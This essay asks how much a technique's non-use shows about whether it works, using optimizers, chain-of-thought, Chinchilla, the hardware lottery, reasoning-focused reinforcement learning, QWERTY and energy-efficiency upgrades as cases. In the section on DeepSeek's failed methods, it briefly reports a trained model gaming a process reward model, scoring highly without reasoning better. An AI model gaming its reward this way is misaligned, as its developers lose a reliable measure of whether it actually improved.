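One of the matrix methods did come into wide use. Muon, which Keller Jordan and others published in 2024, combines recent information about how to reduce the loss into one matrix per layer. It then rescales the matrix so that the update is equally strong in every direction instead of being dominated by a few. Muon first did well in public contests to train small models quickly. The PyTorch software project cites a 35 percent gain in training speed over AdamW in one such contest, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model that reached its target about 25 percent sooner.

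The Chinese company Moonshot AI tried Muon on larger models. In *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*, Liu, Su and colleagues (2025) report that the original version's advantage shrank as they added parameters and training text, because some parameters kept growing. They added weight decay and adjusted the size of the updates to suit matrices of different shapes. In a model with 0.8 billion parameters, the original Muon learned quickly at first, but the version with weight decay finished ahead of both the original and AdamW. In their scaling experiments, Muon matched AdamW with about 52 percent of the compute.

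Moonshot then trained Moonlight, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to only a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. About 3 billion of Moonlight's 16 billion parameters were active for any one token. Later in 2025 the company used a variant of Muon for Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters. Zhipu AI used Muon for GLM-4.5 and GLM-5, and DeepSeek used it for DeepSeek-V4, whose largest version has 1.6 trillion parameters. The *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) report gives faster convergence and more stable training as the reasons, though DeepSeek kept AdamW for a few parts of the model. *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (Hernanz, 2026) reports that by October 2026 most of the leading open mixture-of-experts models used Muon for their weight matrices.

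This is hard to reconcile with an advantage of 1.1 times that was still falling. When Wen and colleagues extrapolated their results to 7 billion parameters and the standard amount of text, they predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW. Batch size may again be part of the explanation. Khona, Vavre and colleagues at the chip company NVIDIA trained models of up to 72 billion parameters with batches of 25 million to 100 million tokens (*SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, 2026). The Stanford team's best AdamW setting for its smallest model used batches of about half a million. AdamW got worse with very large batches, while Muon and SOAP held up. Large batches matter to developers because more chips can share the work, so the run finishes sooner. A careful test on small models could easily fail to show this benefit.

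Muon's gains over AdamW were modest at NVIDIA's ordinary batch size. A model with 30 billion parameters scored 73.7 percent with Muon and 73.4 with AdamW on a broad test of knowledge, and 82.5 against 79.7 in mathematics, with no difference in programming. The 72-billion-parameter model was trained with batches twice as large for Muon as for AdamW. With Muon, it scored higher in programming (63.5 against 59.0) but lower in mathematics (80.8 against 84.0).

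The shrinking advantage may also be fixable. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026), including several of the Stanford researchers, replaced weight decay with a rule that keeps the overall size of each weight matrix fixed. With this change, Muon was 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast as standard methods with weight decay, measured in training tokens, in models of up to 1.2 billion parameters. These models were no larger than those in the first study, so the result does not settle what happens at the scale of Kimi K2.

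Some developers had trouble with Muon. Hernanz describes preliminary runs of Laguna M.1 in which the experts began to fail after about 450 billion tokens, layer by layer, until training broke down. Those runs used Muon without Moonshot's adjustment to the size of the updates. A shorter test would have missed the problem. NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Ultra with AdamW even though its own researchers had found Muon better, which an outsider would not have guessed from that model alone.

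Moonshot's success with Muon was also partly luck. *Dion3* (2026), a paper on a related optimizer, attributes that success partly to software that happened to store data in a form that suited Muon. Later releases dropped that form. Moonshot's models also consisted mostly of small matrices, on which Muon's extra calculation takes little compute. Another company could have run the same test with a different set-up and correctly concluded that Muon was too slow for its own use.

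Muon's history also supports the efficiency argument to some extent. It was quickly adopted, appearing in a trillion-parameter model less than a year after publication. But it belongs to an older family of matrix optimizers that includes Shampoo, which dates from 2018. Khona and colleagues say that such methods had seen limited use in large models because they were unstable and needed a lot of computing resources. For several years, non-use correctly indicated that these methods were not worth using with the software of the time, but it did not show that the idea was bad.

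### How often published improvements hold up

Doubts about rival optimizers were reasonable even before the Stanford tests, because most published improvements to language models fare badly when somebody else tests them. The best-known evidence comes from a Google paper, *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021). Narang, Chung and colleagues rebuilt dozens of proposed changes to the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, in the same software and compared them on the same tasks. Most brought no meaningful improvement. Most of those that helped were either small changes or ones that researchers had developed in that software, which suggests that many of the original gains depended on details of implementation.

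A few changes did well, including a different activation function (the simple operation applied to numbers inside each layer), a way of keeping those numbers in range with less computation, and mixture-of-experts layers. All three are now common in large open models. This case largely fits the efficiency argument, since the field adopted what passed a fair test and ignored most of the rest.

Later re-tests of optimizers, which Wen and colleagues review, mostly fit the same pattern. Schmidt and colleagues found in 2021 that unequal tuning could explain most of the claimed speedups. In 2023 Kaddour and colleagues found that well-tuned AdamW remained competitive for training two older kinds of language model. But in AlgoPerf, a public competition, matrix methods did bring real speedups across several kinds of task. In 2022 Tay and colleagues compared ten model designs and found that the best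 one at one size was often not the best at another. A single re-test, including Google's, is therefore less decisive than it looks.

The low success rate should affect the prior. Suppose 15 percent of published improvements of some kind are real. If each of the four links between working and visible use holds with 80 percent probability, non-use lowers the probability that a technique works only from 15 to about 10 percent. The sceptic who says "if it worked, they would be using it" may then be right to doubt the technique, but mostly because of the poor record of similar papers rather than because nobody uses it.

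### Step-by-step reasoning

In 2020, people playing with GPT-3 noticed that it answered better when they had it write out its reasoning first. The writer Gwern Branwen lists early examples in his *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory*. Several come from the video-games board of the forum 4chan, where users were playing a text adventure that ran on GPT-3. One of them had a fictional character work through an arithmetic problem. Two other examples are Twitter posts from 17 July 2020. Another user wrote that year that it helped to have GPT-3 add an internal monologue in parentheses.

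Researchers caught up slowly. In 2021, Nye and colleagues trained models to use a "scratchpad" for intermediate steps. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, published by Wei and colleagues in January 2022, made the method famous. When they put a few worked examples before each question, Google's largest model went from solving 18 percent of primary-school mathematics problems to 57 percent. A few months later, Kojima and colleagues got a similar effect without examples by adding "Let's think step by step" before the answer. This raised the score of a version of GPT-3 on a set of arithmetic problems from 18 to 79 percent.

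Anyone with access to GPT-3 could have tried this in an afternoon, so the effort required cannot explain the delay. Hobbyists had tried it, but they had only screenshots of single successes to show, and few researchers were likely to look for new methods on a video-games forum. Nobody had published a count of right and wrong answers with and without the reasoning. During those eighteen months, "if this helped, the laboratories would be doing it" would have been a bad argument against a large effect that was easy to check.

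The sceptic has some excuse. Forums are full of tricks that do nothing, and a year and a half is not long. An ordinary university test might also have failed. Wei and colleagues found that writing out the reasoning helped only in models with around 100 billion parameters or more, and that smaller models produced fluent but illogical steps. A careful researcher who tried the method on a small model in 2020 would have had good grounds to drop it. (Training models to reason at length by reinforcement learning, which rewards them for right answers, came later and needed more than a change of wording.)

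### Chinchilla

A developer with a fixed amount of compute can train a large model on a little text or a smaller model on more. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published a rule for this choice, based on experiments with many models. Under this rule, a developer with ten times more compute would make the model about 5.5 times larger and use about 1.8 times more text. Developers built very large models following this rule. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and Gopher, announced in 2021, had 280 billion, but OpenAI and DeepMind trained each on only about 300 billion tokens.

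DeepMind then tested the rule again. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They concluded that model size and training text should grow in equal proportion, so with ten times the compute, each should be about 3.2 times larger. To check this at full scale, they used about the same compute as Gopher to train Chinchilla, a model a quarter of the size, on more than four times as much text. Chinchilla beat Gopher on nearly all their tests, scoring 67.5 percent against 60 on a broad knowledge test, and needed much less compute to run.

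Before 2022, no leading developer trained smaller models for longer, but these expert teams were relying on the same paper. Their agreement was therefore weaker evidence than it seemed, much as in an informational cascade. Checking the paper's rule directly would have meant paying for a second Gopher-sized run to find out whether the first had been a mistake.

The flawed rule itself came from experiments on small models. Hoffmann and colleagues blamed how Kaplan's team had scheduled the learning rate. In 2024 Porian and colleagues traced the error to other details, including how the team had counted the compute in a model's last layer and tuned its optimizer. Few readers would have suspected that such details could misdirect some of the most expensive training runs of the time.

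Developers have since gone far beyond Chinchilla's proportions. Apte (2026) collects the figures for three recent open models in *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better*. The table lists them with those for Gopher and Chinchilla, and for the mixture-of-experts models it counts only the parameters active for each token.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
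| Gopher (2021) | 280 billion | 0.3 trillion | about 1 |
| Chinchilla (2022) | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | about 480 |
| GLM-4.5 (2025) | 32 billion | 22 trillion | about 700 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 49 billion | 32 trillion | about 650 |

None of the recent models in this table follows the 20-token rule, but that doesn't show that the rule failed. The rule gives the best model for a fixed training budget, but a developer also pays to run the model every time somebody uses it. Developers pay for training only once, so it can make sense to spend extra on training a smaller model that is cheap to run. Apte adds that mixture-of-experts models do best with more text per active parameter anyway, though not by enough to explain ratios this high.

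### Why tests are missing or out of sight

The main obstacle to proper testing is the amount of computing it takes. *No Second Run* (2026), a report by SII and Xinxu AI on training a model with 30 billion parameters, puts a single full run at hundreds of thousands of GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) over several months. Most projects have enough computing for only one such run. Even an experiment that isolates the effect of one change takes weeks of chip time, so teams never test most of their ideas from beginning to end.

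They therefore change many things at once. The same project ran two shorter pilots before its main run. At the same point in training, the average score on 22 tests rose from 47.8 in the first pilot to 52.0 in the second and 56.8 in the main run. The team had changed both the training text and the method between runs, and it does not credit the gain to any single change. Hernanz gives another example, a model called Trinity Large. When its experts failed in early runs, the developers made six changes together and did not test which had helped. Developers who work this way can keep a useless change because the whole recipe succeeded, or drop a good one because the recipe failed.

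Failures also tend to stay private. A company that reports one mainly saves its competitors from repeating it, and academic journals have usually preferred positive results. Even within a team, people forget. The team on the 30-billion-parameter project found that when it wasted effort, it was typically by reinvestigating a question someone had settled weeks earlier. It built a shared record of what it had tried and why those attempts had failed, and AI agents searched that record. This helps the team, but outsiders still cannot tell whether a technique failed or nobody tried it.

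Small tests fill some of the gap, but they can be wrong in either direction. SOAP is an example of both. To save computation, the public version of its software refreshed part of its information only every few steps, and left out the newest data when it did. Khona and colleagues at NVIDIA found that this made training unstable with large batches. In a model with 0.6 billion parameters the instability died away, so SOAP would have passed a small test. In one with 8 billion, training broke down. A company that had gone straight to the larger model would have recorded a failure, although the software's shortcut was at fault. When the NVIDIA team refreshed the information at every step and included the newest data, SOAP did about as well as Muon.

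A test's choice of measure can mislead as much as its size. Developers usually adapt a model after its main training, and *No Second Run* warns that scores before this step do not reliably predict the ranking afterwards. In the training run it describes, some scores seemed to stop improving while the model was still getting better at learning from later training. A team that judged a new method by the early scores could have rejected one that would have helped later. Early scores can also be too favourable, because mixing examples of finished answers into the main training too early can raise them while leaving less room for improvement.

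Small tests are still worth running because they are often the only affordable evidence, and they can expose inflated claims, as the Stanford comparison did with models of no more than 1.2 billion parameters. They are most reliable when the result holds across a range of model sizes with no clear trend. If an advantage steadily shrinks or grows with model size, any prediction for a very large model is a guess, like the prediction that Muon would fall behind at 7 billion parameters.

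### Ranking the silences

Non-use can follow a reported test failure, an unreported test, or no test at all, and these are very different as evidence. Suppose, for example, that a technique has a 30 percent chance of working and that a full-scale test gives the right answer 90 percent of the time. Suppose also that a company lets outsiders see half of its successes, by publishing them or using them openly, and reports one failure in ten.

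| What happened | Likelihood ratio in favour of failure | Probability that it works |
|---|---|---|
| A company tested it at scale and reported a failure | 9 | 5% |
| A company tested it at scale and reported nothing | 1.6 | 21% |
| Nobody tested it | 1 | 30% |

The middle row depends heavily on how often outsiders see the company's successes. If they would see 90 percent of them instead of half, silence after a test would lower the probability to 9 percent, nearly as far as a reported failure would. But an outsider usually doesn't know whether a test took place. If the chance of a test is only 20 percent, silence lowers the probability from 30 to 29 percent under the original assumptions.

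A reported failure deserves the most weight, but its details matter. Developers disagree about whether Muon should also train the router, the part of a mixture-of-experts model that chooses the experts. The Qwen3.8-Flash-Next report says that Muon made the router unstable early on and brought no significant gain later. According to Hernanz, no other model report gives reasons for its choice, and none includes data comparing the options. His own experiments favoured Muon for the router, but his models had about 50 to 2,000 times fewer active parameters than the models in those reports. The reported failure is a good reason for caution with a model like Qwen's, but only weak evidence that training the router with Muon fails everywhere.

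If experienced engineers looked at an untested idea and decided it wasn't worth testing, their judgement is some evidence that it fails, though much weaker evidence than a test result, but if they never heard of the idea, the fact that they don't use it is no evidence.

In July 2026 Apte proposed weakening Muon's weight decay as the learning rate falls, which takes only a few lines of code. In his largest experiment, with 0.93 billion parameters, this reached the same loss in 30 percent fewer steps, and the gain generally increased with model size. If no large model were using it by the end of 2026, that would be only weak evidence against it, because developers would have had only a few months to hear of it, test it and finish a run. A better reason for doubt is that Apte gave both versions identical settings, which the Stanford comparison showed can make one method look much better than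 it is. Tuning each version separately on his own small models would answer that objection, and would take far less time than waiting to see what the large developers do.

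## Whether the things it depends on existed

Even a fair test can show little benefit from a good technique if something it depends on doesn't exist yet. Suppose a new training method would cut a company's costs by 1 percent on today's chips. A new kind of chip would cut them by 10 percent without the method, and the two together would cut them by 40 percent. Engineers who test the method before the chip exists will find a saving of 1 percent, and they should drop the method if switching to it costs more than that. Once the company has the chip, the same method saves a further 30 percent of the original costs.

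Two things are complements when the gain from having both is larger than the sum of the gains from having each alone. If *g* is the gain compared with having neither, then:

*g*(method and complement) > *g*(method) + *g*(complement)

Subtracting *g*(complement) from both sides shows that the method adds more with the complement than it does alone. A test without the complement measures only *g*(method), which is a poor guide to how much the method adds when the complement is present.

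The supplier of the complement has the same problem. A chip maker sees a gain of 10 percent, not 40, with the methods in use, and may decide the chip isn't worth designing. Both sides can then wait for each other indefinitely, even though each has judged its own position correctly.

### Neural networks before 2012

A neural network is a program made of layers of simple units, and training adjusts the strength of the connections between them. Today's language models are all neural networks. In the 2000s, however, many AI researchers had abandoned the approach, even though its main methods were decades old. Backpropagation starts from the error in a network's output and works backwards through the layers to calculate how each connection should change. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) dates its invention to 1963, with reinventions in 1976 and the 1980s. Convolutional networks, which look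 for the same small patterns in every part of an image, date from 1982, and Yann LeCun and colleagues trained one with backpropagation in 1989.

These networks worked on small images. Banks used LeCun's to read cheques, and at one point it read more than 10 percent of those deposited in the United States, according to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*. The networks did poorly on larger and more complex images. By 2008 many researchers had moved to support vector machines, a mathematically tidier way of sorting examples into classes.

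Ordinary processors partly held neural networks back, because they carry out complicated instructions more or less in sequence, while a neural network needs an enormous number of simple multiplications that could all happen at once. Graphics processors (GPUs), which chip makers developed mainly for video games, can do many such calculations at the same time. After Nvidia released software in the mid-2000s that let people program its GPUs for other purposes, a few researchers tried them on neural networks. Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009), in *Large-Scale Deep Unsupervised Learning Using Graphics Processors*, cut the training time of a network with 100 million parameters from several weeks to about a day. That year Geoffrey Hinton, who had promoted neural networks for decades, told a thousand machine-learning researchers to buy Nvidia's cards.

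The clearest test of the missing-complement explanation came a year later. Earlier experiments had suggested that deep networks (those with many layers) trained with plain backpropagation did no better than shallow ones. Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010), in *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, asked whether such networks really failed or just needed more training. They built five, with two to nine hidden layers and up to 12 million connections, and trained them on a GPU that ran the main calculations 40 times faster than an ordinary processor. They used MNIST, a standard collection of 60,000 handwritten digits for training, and slightly distorted every image anew in each round so that a network was rarely trained on the same one twice.

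Their best network misread 35 of 10,000 test digits, compared with 39 for the previous record, which used a more complicated method. The network trained for about 115 hours on a GPU and would have needed roughly half a year without one. Four fewer errors is a tiny improvement, but the experiment showed that an old, unfashionable algorithm had needed more computation rather than replacement. *My First Deep Learning System of 1991 + Deep Learning Timeline 1962-2013* (2013) records that neural networks had also won three handwriting competitions in 2009, so someone watching closely had reasons to reconsider them before the rest of the field did.

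The 2012 ImageNet competition changed most researchers' minds. ImageNet is a collection of 14 million labelled photographs that Fei-Fei Li's team released in 2009. The yearly contest used 1.4 million of them in 1,000 categories and allowed a program five guesses per picture. Hinton and his students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever entered AlexNet, a convolutional network trained on two GPUs, which got about 85 percent of the pictures right, 10 percentage points more than the previous year's winner. On the 2010 contest's pictures, AlexNet's error rate was 17.0 percent, against 25.7 percent for the best earlier method, according to *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016), a summary of the team's paper. By 2015 the winning error rate was 3.57 percent, with networks of up to 152 layers.

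### The hardware lottery, and the case for data

Hooker uses this history as her main example of the "hardware lottery", in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Ideas that lose can look bad for decades. She compares this to the opening of *Anna Karenina*, where happy families are all alike but each unhappy family is unhappy in its own way. In the same way, an idea needs many things to go right, and the lack of any one of them is enough to make it fail.

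Some people argued in essays in the 1980s that neural networks would need massively parallel computers, and several groups built special chips for neural networks. Those chips were short-lived because there were too few buyers to pay for repeated redesigns. Hooker estimated in 2020 that developing a new chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years. Neural networks got suitable hardware only because millions of people wanted to play video games, which created a market for GPUs. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later another team did the same job with two processor cores and four GPUs.

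The objection is that neural networks needed labelled data as well as chips. When Li started on ImageNet, she and her student Jia Deng calculated that Princeton undergraduates would need more than 18 years to label the pictures. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for hiring people to do small online tasks, cut this to two years. AlexNet had 60 million parameters, compared with 60,000 in LeCun's 1998 network, and even with a large enough computer, LeCun would not have had the pictures to train a network of that size in the 1990s. A later edition of *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, the paper that introduced AlexNet, similarly attributes the disappointments of the 1980s to a shortage of both labelled data and computation.

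The contest and MNIST results fit the pattern we would expect if large datasets, GPUs and neural networks were complements. Support vector machines won the contest in 2010 and 2011, but by Li's account they barely improved on existing work, so the data did little without neural networks. On MNIST, Cireşan's team had GPUs and neural networks but only a small set of digits, and beat the record by four errors. The large jump came when all three were combined. This comparison isn't a controlled experiment, because reading digits and recognising photographs are different tasks and MNIST had little room left for improvement.

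Some of the delay had nothing to do with missing complements. Researchers had often started training from badly chosen connection strengths, and AlexNet used a simpler activation function than most earlier networks. They could have tried better choices on the computers they already had. Even so, a researcher in 2005 who chose support vector machines for a paper due in 2006 was probably making the right choice, but anyone who concluded that neural networks would never do better was mistaken.

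Hooker expects the lottery to get worse as chip makers design chips more narrowly for today's networks. Her example is capsule networks, a 2017 design for recognising objects from any angle. They run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on GPUs and similar chips. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same concern about text diffusion, which refines a whole passage at once instead of writing it piece by piece and may lose out because chips are better suited to transformers.

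These are good reasons why few people would build large versions of either design, but they are not evidence that large versions would work well. Hooker concedes that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware, so supporters of any failed idea can use the hardware lottery as a convenient excuse. Their explanation is more credible when they can identify how the chips hold the idea back and show that its results improve as that obstacle shrinks, as Cireşan and colleagues did for deep networks.

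### Learning to reason from answers that can be checked

A technique can also depend on a better model. *STaR* (Zelikman et al., 2022) introduced a way for a language model to improve its own reasoning without anyone having to write the reasoning by hand. The model writes out its reasoning for many questions with known answers. When it gets one wrong, the researchers give it the right answer, and it tries to write reasoning that leads there. They then fine-tune the model on the reasoning that ended in right answers, and repeat the process.

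The experiments used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. With the method, it reached 72.5 percent on common-sense questions, against 60.0 percent when fine-tuned on answers alone. On primary-school mathematics it rose from 5.8 to 10.7 percent. The method failed with the older and smaller GPT-2 even on arithmetic, because it needs a model that already finds some right answers by reasoning. It also worked poorly on yes-or-no questions, where a model is often right by luck and then learns from bad reasoning.

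For more than two years, no leading developer released a model built mainly around this kind of training. Then, in September 2024, OpenAI released o1, which it had trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, o1 solved 74 percent of the problems on a single attempt, compared with 12 percent for OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o. OpenAI published little about how it trained o1.

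The Chinese company DeepSeek published much more in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters, and trained a version called R1-Zero without showing it any worked examples of reasoning. For each question, the model wrote 16 answers. Simple rules checked the format of each answer and whether it was correct, either by comparing it with the known answer or by running the code. Training made the model more likely to produce answers like those that scored above the average of the 16. R1-Zero's AIME score rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent, and to 86.7 percent when it took the most common of many answers.

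R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English. DeepSeek therefore started training the finished model, R1, on a few thousand readable examples, then alternated reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on about 800,000 samples, as *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes. R1 scored 79.8 percent on AIME and 97.3 percent on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and outperformed 96 percent of human participants in online programming contests. These results were about the same as o1's.

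One explanation for the delay is that earlier models were too weak. If a model gets a problem right with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of 16 answers is right is 1 − (1 − *p*)^16. When all 16 are wrong, the model has no correct answer to learn from. The chance of at least one right answer is only 1.6 percent when *p* is 0.1 percent, but 93 percent when *p* is 15.6 percent. A fair test of the method would therefore find almost no benefit on the weaker model and a large one on the stronger model.

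DeepSeek's failures support this. Its team first tried reinforcement learning on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, but saw no meaningful improvement on AIME, and the models tended to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports a compatible result from artificial problems, where the researchers controlled everything the model had seen. Reinforcement learning extended what a model could do only if earlier training had given it some grounding and the problems were hard but not out of reach.

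The other explanation is that nobody had tried hard enough. A weak model can start on easier problems, so a low score on hard ones doesn't rule the method out. DeepSeek estimated that R1's reinforcement learning and related data cost about $294,000 in rented computing, roughly a twentieth of what it reported for the base model's final training run. Neither figure includes failed experiments or salaries. OpenAI had released GPT-4, a far stronger model than GPT-J, in March 2023, a year and a half before o1. Cost alone would not have stopped a large developer from trying something similar then, and some may have been doing so in private.

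Smaller models also turned out to be less limited than DeepSeek's first attempts suggest. An existing 32-billion-parameter model scored 72.6 percent on AIME after the team fine-tuned it on R1's outputs, while a model of the same size trained directly with reinforcement learning scored only 47.0 percent. The smaller model could use long reasoning once it had a stronger model's examples to copy, but it was much worse at discovering how to reason that way on its own.

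Weak base models are probably the better explanation for why rewarding right answers wasn't adopted in 2022, when STaR improved GPT-J at mathematics but left it far from useful. They are a less convincing explanation for late 2023 and early 2024, when much stronger models existed but someone still had to build good sets of checkable problems and keep a long training run stable. An outsider who argued in 2023 that the method must not work, because no product used it, would have been proved wrong within about a year.

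### Reading a report of failure

The R1 paper also describes two methods that DeepSeek tried and dropped. The first was a process reward model, a second model that scores each step of the reasoning instead of only the final answer. The team found it hard to define a step and to judge automatically whether one was correct. The model being trained also learned to get high scores without reasoning better, and retraining the scorer to prevent this took extra computing. The second was Monte Carlo tree search, which explores many possible continuations and concentrates on the promising ones, as DeepMind's Go-playing programs did. Text has far more possible continuations than a board game, and the team could not train a good enough model to tell which partial answers were promising.

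A capable team at DeepSeek made a real attempt with a large model, so anyone planning to try the same thing should expect the same trouble. But the team was comparing both methods with a simpler one that already worked well, so it had little reason to keep fixing them. Its results show that these versions weren't worth the effort for DeepSeek at that time. The paper says that the failures do not mean the approaches cannot produce good reasoning models, and that process reward models can help choose among finished answers.

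DeepSeek's report also explains why the two methods failed. Both lacked a reliable way to judge unfinished reasoning. If someone develops one, DeepSeek's failures will be much weaker evidence against either method. They would remain good evidence if the cause had been something that better judging couldn't fix.

### Switching costs and the QWERTY keyboard

Even when everything a new technique depends on exists, people may keep using an older standard because switching is expensive, which economists call lock-in. Puffert's *Path Dependence* describes the economist Brian Arthur's simple model of how lock-in can start. Technique A is worth 10 to its first user and gains 1 for every ten people who adopt it, while technique B starts at 4 and gains 3. B would catch up after 30 adoptions and be far better after 90. But each newcomer compares the techniques' current values, so everyone picks A and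 nobody finds out how good B could have become.

An AI technique can be in B's position if engineers have spent years improving software for its rival. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, who are sceptical of lock-in, point out that an owner of B who foresees its value can subsidise the first users and recover the money later. This works less well if nobody owns the technique, or if nobody can foresee that it will improve.

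The standard example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, argues that its inventor arranged the keys partly to stop an early typewriter from jamming. Later machines did not have this problem, but by then typists were learning to touch-type on QWERTY. Offices bought QWERTY machines because typists knew the layout, which gave new typists a reason to learn it. Manufacturers could change their keyboards cheaply, but trained typists could not easily change their habits, so manufacturers adapted to the typists. David concluded that competition had settled too early on "the wrong system".

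David's evidence against QWERTY came mainly from a rival layout that August Dvorak patented in the 1930s. David cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which the gain in speed repaid the cost of retraining typists within ten days of their return to full-time work. Liebowitz and Margolis replied in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) that they had found "virtually no evidence" that QWERTY was inferior. They retold the story of the Navy study for a wider audience in Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996). They had trouble finding a copy of the study and eventually got one from an organisation that promoted Dvorak's keyboard.

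In the study, 14 typists retrained on Dvorak's layout and went from 32 to 56 words a minute, a gain of 75 percent. Another 18 had extra training on QWERTY and gained 28 percent. But the study compared the first and last tests for the Dvorak group, whereas for the QWERTY group it compared the averages of the first four and last four. Liebowitz and Margolis calculate that averaging the early tests alone cut QWERTY's measured gain by almost half. They also cite a report that Dvorak, who owned the patent, had run the experiment himself.

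A more careful government study in the 1950s was unfavourable to Dvorak. Ten typists trained on the layout for four hours a day and needed well over 25 days to regain their old speed. After that, they improved more slowly than a matched group who practised on QWERTY. Other studies found that Dvorak had an advantage of a few percent. Puffert reports that the ergonomics expert Donald Norman has estimated about 10 percent, but still accepts that switching would not be worthwhile.

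If retraining on a new keyboard layout takes 100 hours and the layout is 5 percent faster, a typist has to type for roughly 2,000 hours to make up the lost time. At 10 percent it takes 1,000 hours, and at 2 percent it takes 5,000. For many people that is years of typing, so they can reasonably stay with QWERTY whether or not it is the better layout.

Liebowitz and Margolis also used the efficiency argument, which works well here. If the Navy's figures were right, retraining would repay its cost about 23 times in the first year, and it is hard to believe that every employer with a large typing pool would refuse such a return. David had noted that firms rarely pay for skills that workers can take to another employer. That could explain why firms passed up a slow return, but hardly one that recovered the cost in ten days. So employers' failure to adopt Dvorak's layout was strong evidence against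 the Navy's claim, but much weaker evidence against a 5 percent advantage.

The reply is less successful against David's account of how QWERTY won. Puffert notes that it never addressed David's point that independent schools and manuals taught touch typing on QWERTY first. The failure of one example also doesn't show that lock-in is rare. Jane Takes on History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) cites laboratory experiments by Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan in which no market stayed with the worse product, but a laboratory market is easier to coordinate than a national industry.

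Puffert thinks Britain's small coal wagons are a stronger case. The economic historian Peter Scott estimated that larger, modern wagons would have cut the railways' operating costs by about 56 percent. But the collieries owned many of the old wagons, the rules required railways to carry them or pay compensation, and most of the savings would have come only after a large share of the wagons had been replaced. The small wagons lasted until the government nationalised the coal and railway industries after the Second World War. For decades, the absence of larger wagons reflected who owned the existing ones and was almost no evidence about whether larger ones were better.

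### Reopening an old rejection

An old failure can be much weaker evidence against a technique if something the technique depends on was missing at the time and has since become available. Suppose that, before considering an old test, we give a technique a 30 percent chance of working now, and that the test had a 90 percent chance of correctly showing whether it worked under the conditions of the time. If nothing relevant has changed, a failed test lowers the probability to 5 percent. If half of the techniques that work now would have failed then because something they depend on was missing, the probability is 19 percent. If all of them would have failed for that reason, the old result is no evidence about whether the technique works now, and the probability stays at 30 percent.

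The missing complement has to be something specific, or any failed idea can be excused this way. The explanation is more credible if supporters named the complement before it existed, as advocates of parallel computers for neural networks did in the 1980s. The complement also has to be available in sufficient quantity, since a few thousand labelled pictures would not have been enough for AlexNet. If it arrived long ago and competent people have since retried the technique without success, the newer failures count fully against the technique.

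One of the two obstacles to adopting Dvorak's keyboard, the cost of changing the layout, has gone. It was about $5 for a typewriter in the 1930s and is nothing on a computer. Few people have switched, which suggests that cost was never the main obstacle. Typists still need hours to relearn, and no new device has reduced that time.

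## Whether the person who could adopt it would gain

A technique can pass a fair test, with everything it depends on in place, and still go unused because the people who could adopt it would not gain. In the simplest case, a person adopts a technique if

*s* × *g* > *c*

Here *g* is the total gain she expects, *s* is the share of it she would keep, and *c* is the money, time and trouble adoption would take. Outsiders often have an estimate of the gain and know the price. They seldom know how much trouble adoption involves, what potential users believe about the gain, or who would receive it, and all of these can vary between users.

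Economists have studied non-adoption by giving away apparently profitable methods and observing what people did with them. In some studies the non-users were right not to adopt the method, and in others they were missing a real gain.

### Hidden costs and inflated promises

Engineers have long calculated that insulation and similar home improvements would pay for themselves, yet many homeowners don't buy them. The usual explanations are that people lack information, can't borrow the money or are short-sighted. *Do Energy Efficiency Investments Deliver?* (Fowlie, Greenstone and Wolfram, 2018) tests a simpler explanation, that the improvements save less than the engineers say.

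They studied an American government programme that upgrades the homes of low-income families for free. The work is worth about $5,000 per home and consists mostly of insulation, draught-proofing and new furnaces. The programme pays only for measures that an auditor's software projects will save at least as much as they cost. In 2011 the economists took about 30,000 Michigan households that seemed eligible and randomly chose a quarter of them for a recruitment campaign. Staff made almost 7,000 home visits and more than 32,000 phone calls, most of them automated. They also helped with paperwork and sometimes drove people to the programme's offices. Participation was below 1 percent without the campaign and about 6 percent with it. The campaign cost more than $1,000 for each home upgraded.

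Because the choice of households was random, the two groups should have used about the same amount of energy if there had been no campaign. Any difference between them should therefore come from the extra homes that the campaign brought into the programme:

saving per upgraded home = (difference in average energy use) / (difference in participation)

For example, if participation is 5 percentage points higher and average energy use 1 percent lower, the upgrades must have cut energy use in the extra homes by 20 percent. This is about what Fowlie and colleagues found.

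The software had projected savings of $653 a year on an average cost of $4,585, which would be repaid in seven years. The measured savings were about $233 a year. At that rate repayment takes nearly 20 years, but the improvements last only about 16 on average. A homeowner who paid for the work herself would have earned −2.3 percent a year instead of the projected 12 percent. One likely reason is that the software overestimated the homes' pre-upgrade gas use by more than 25 percent.

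A 12 percent return is better than people typically get from shares or property, so it would be odd if millions of homeowners had passed it up. The efficiency argument was right in this case, and non-use was a better guide than the engineers' projections.

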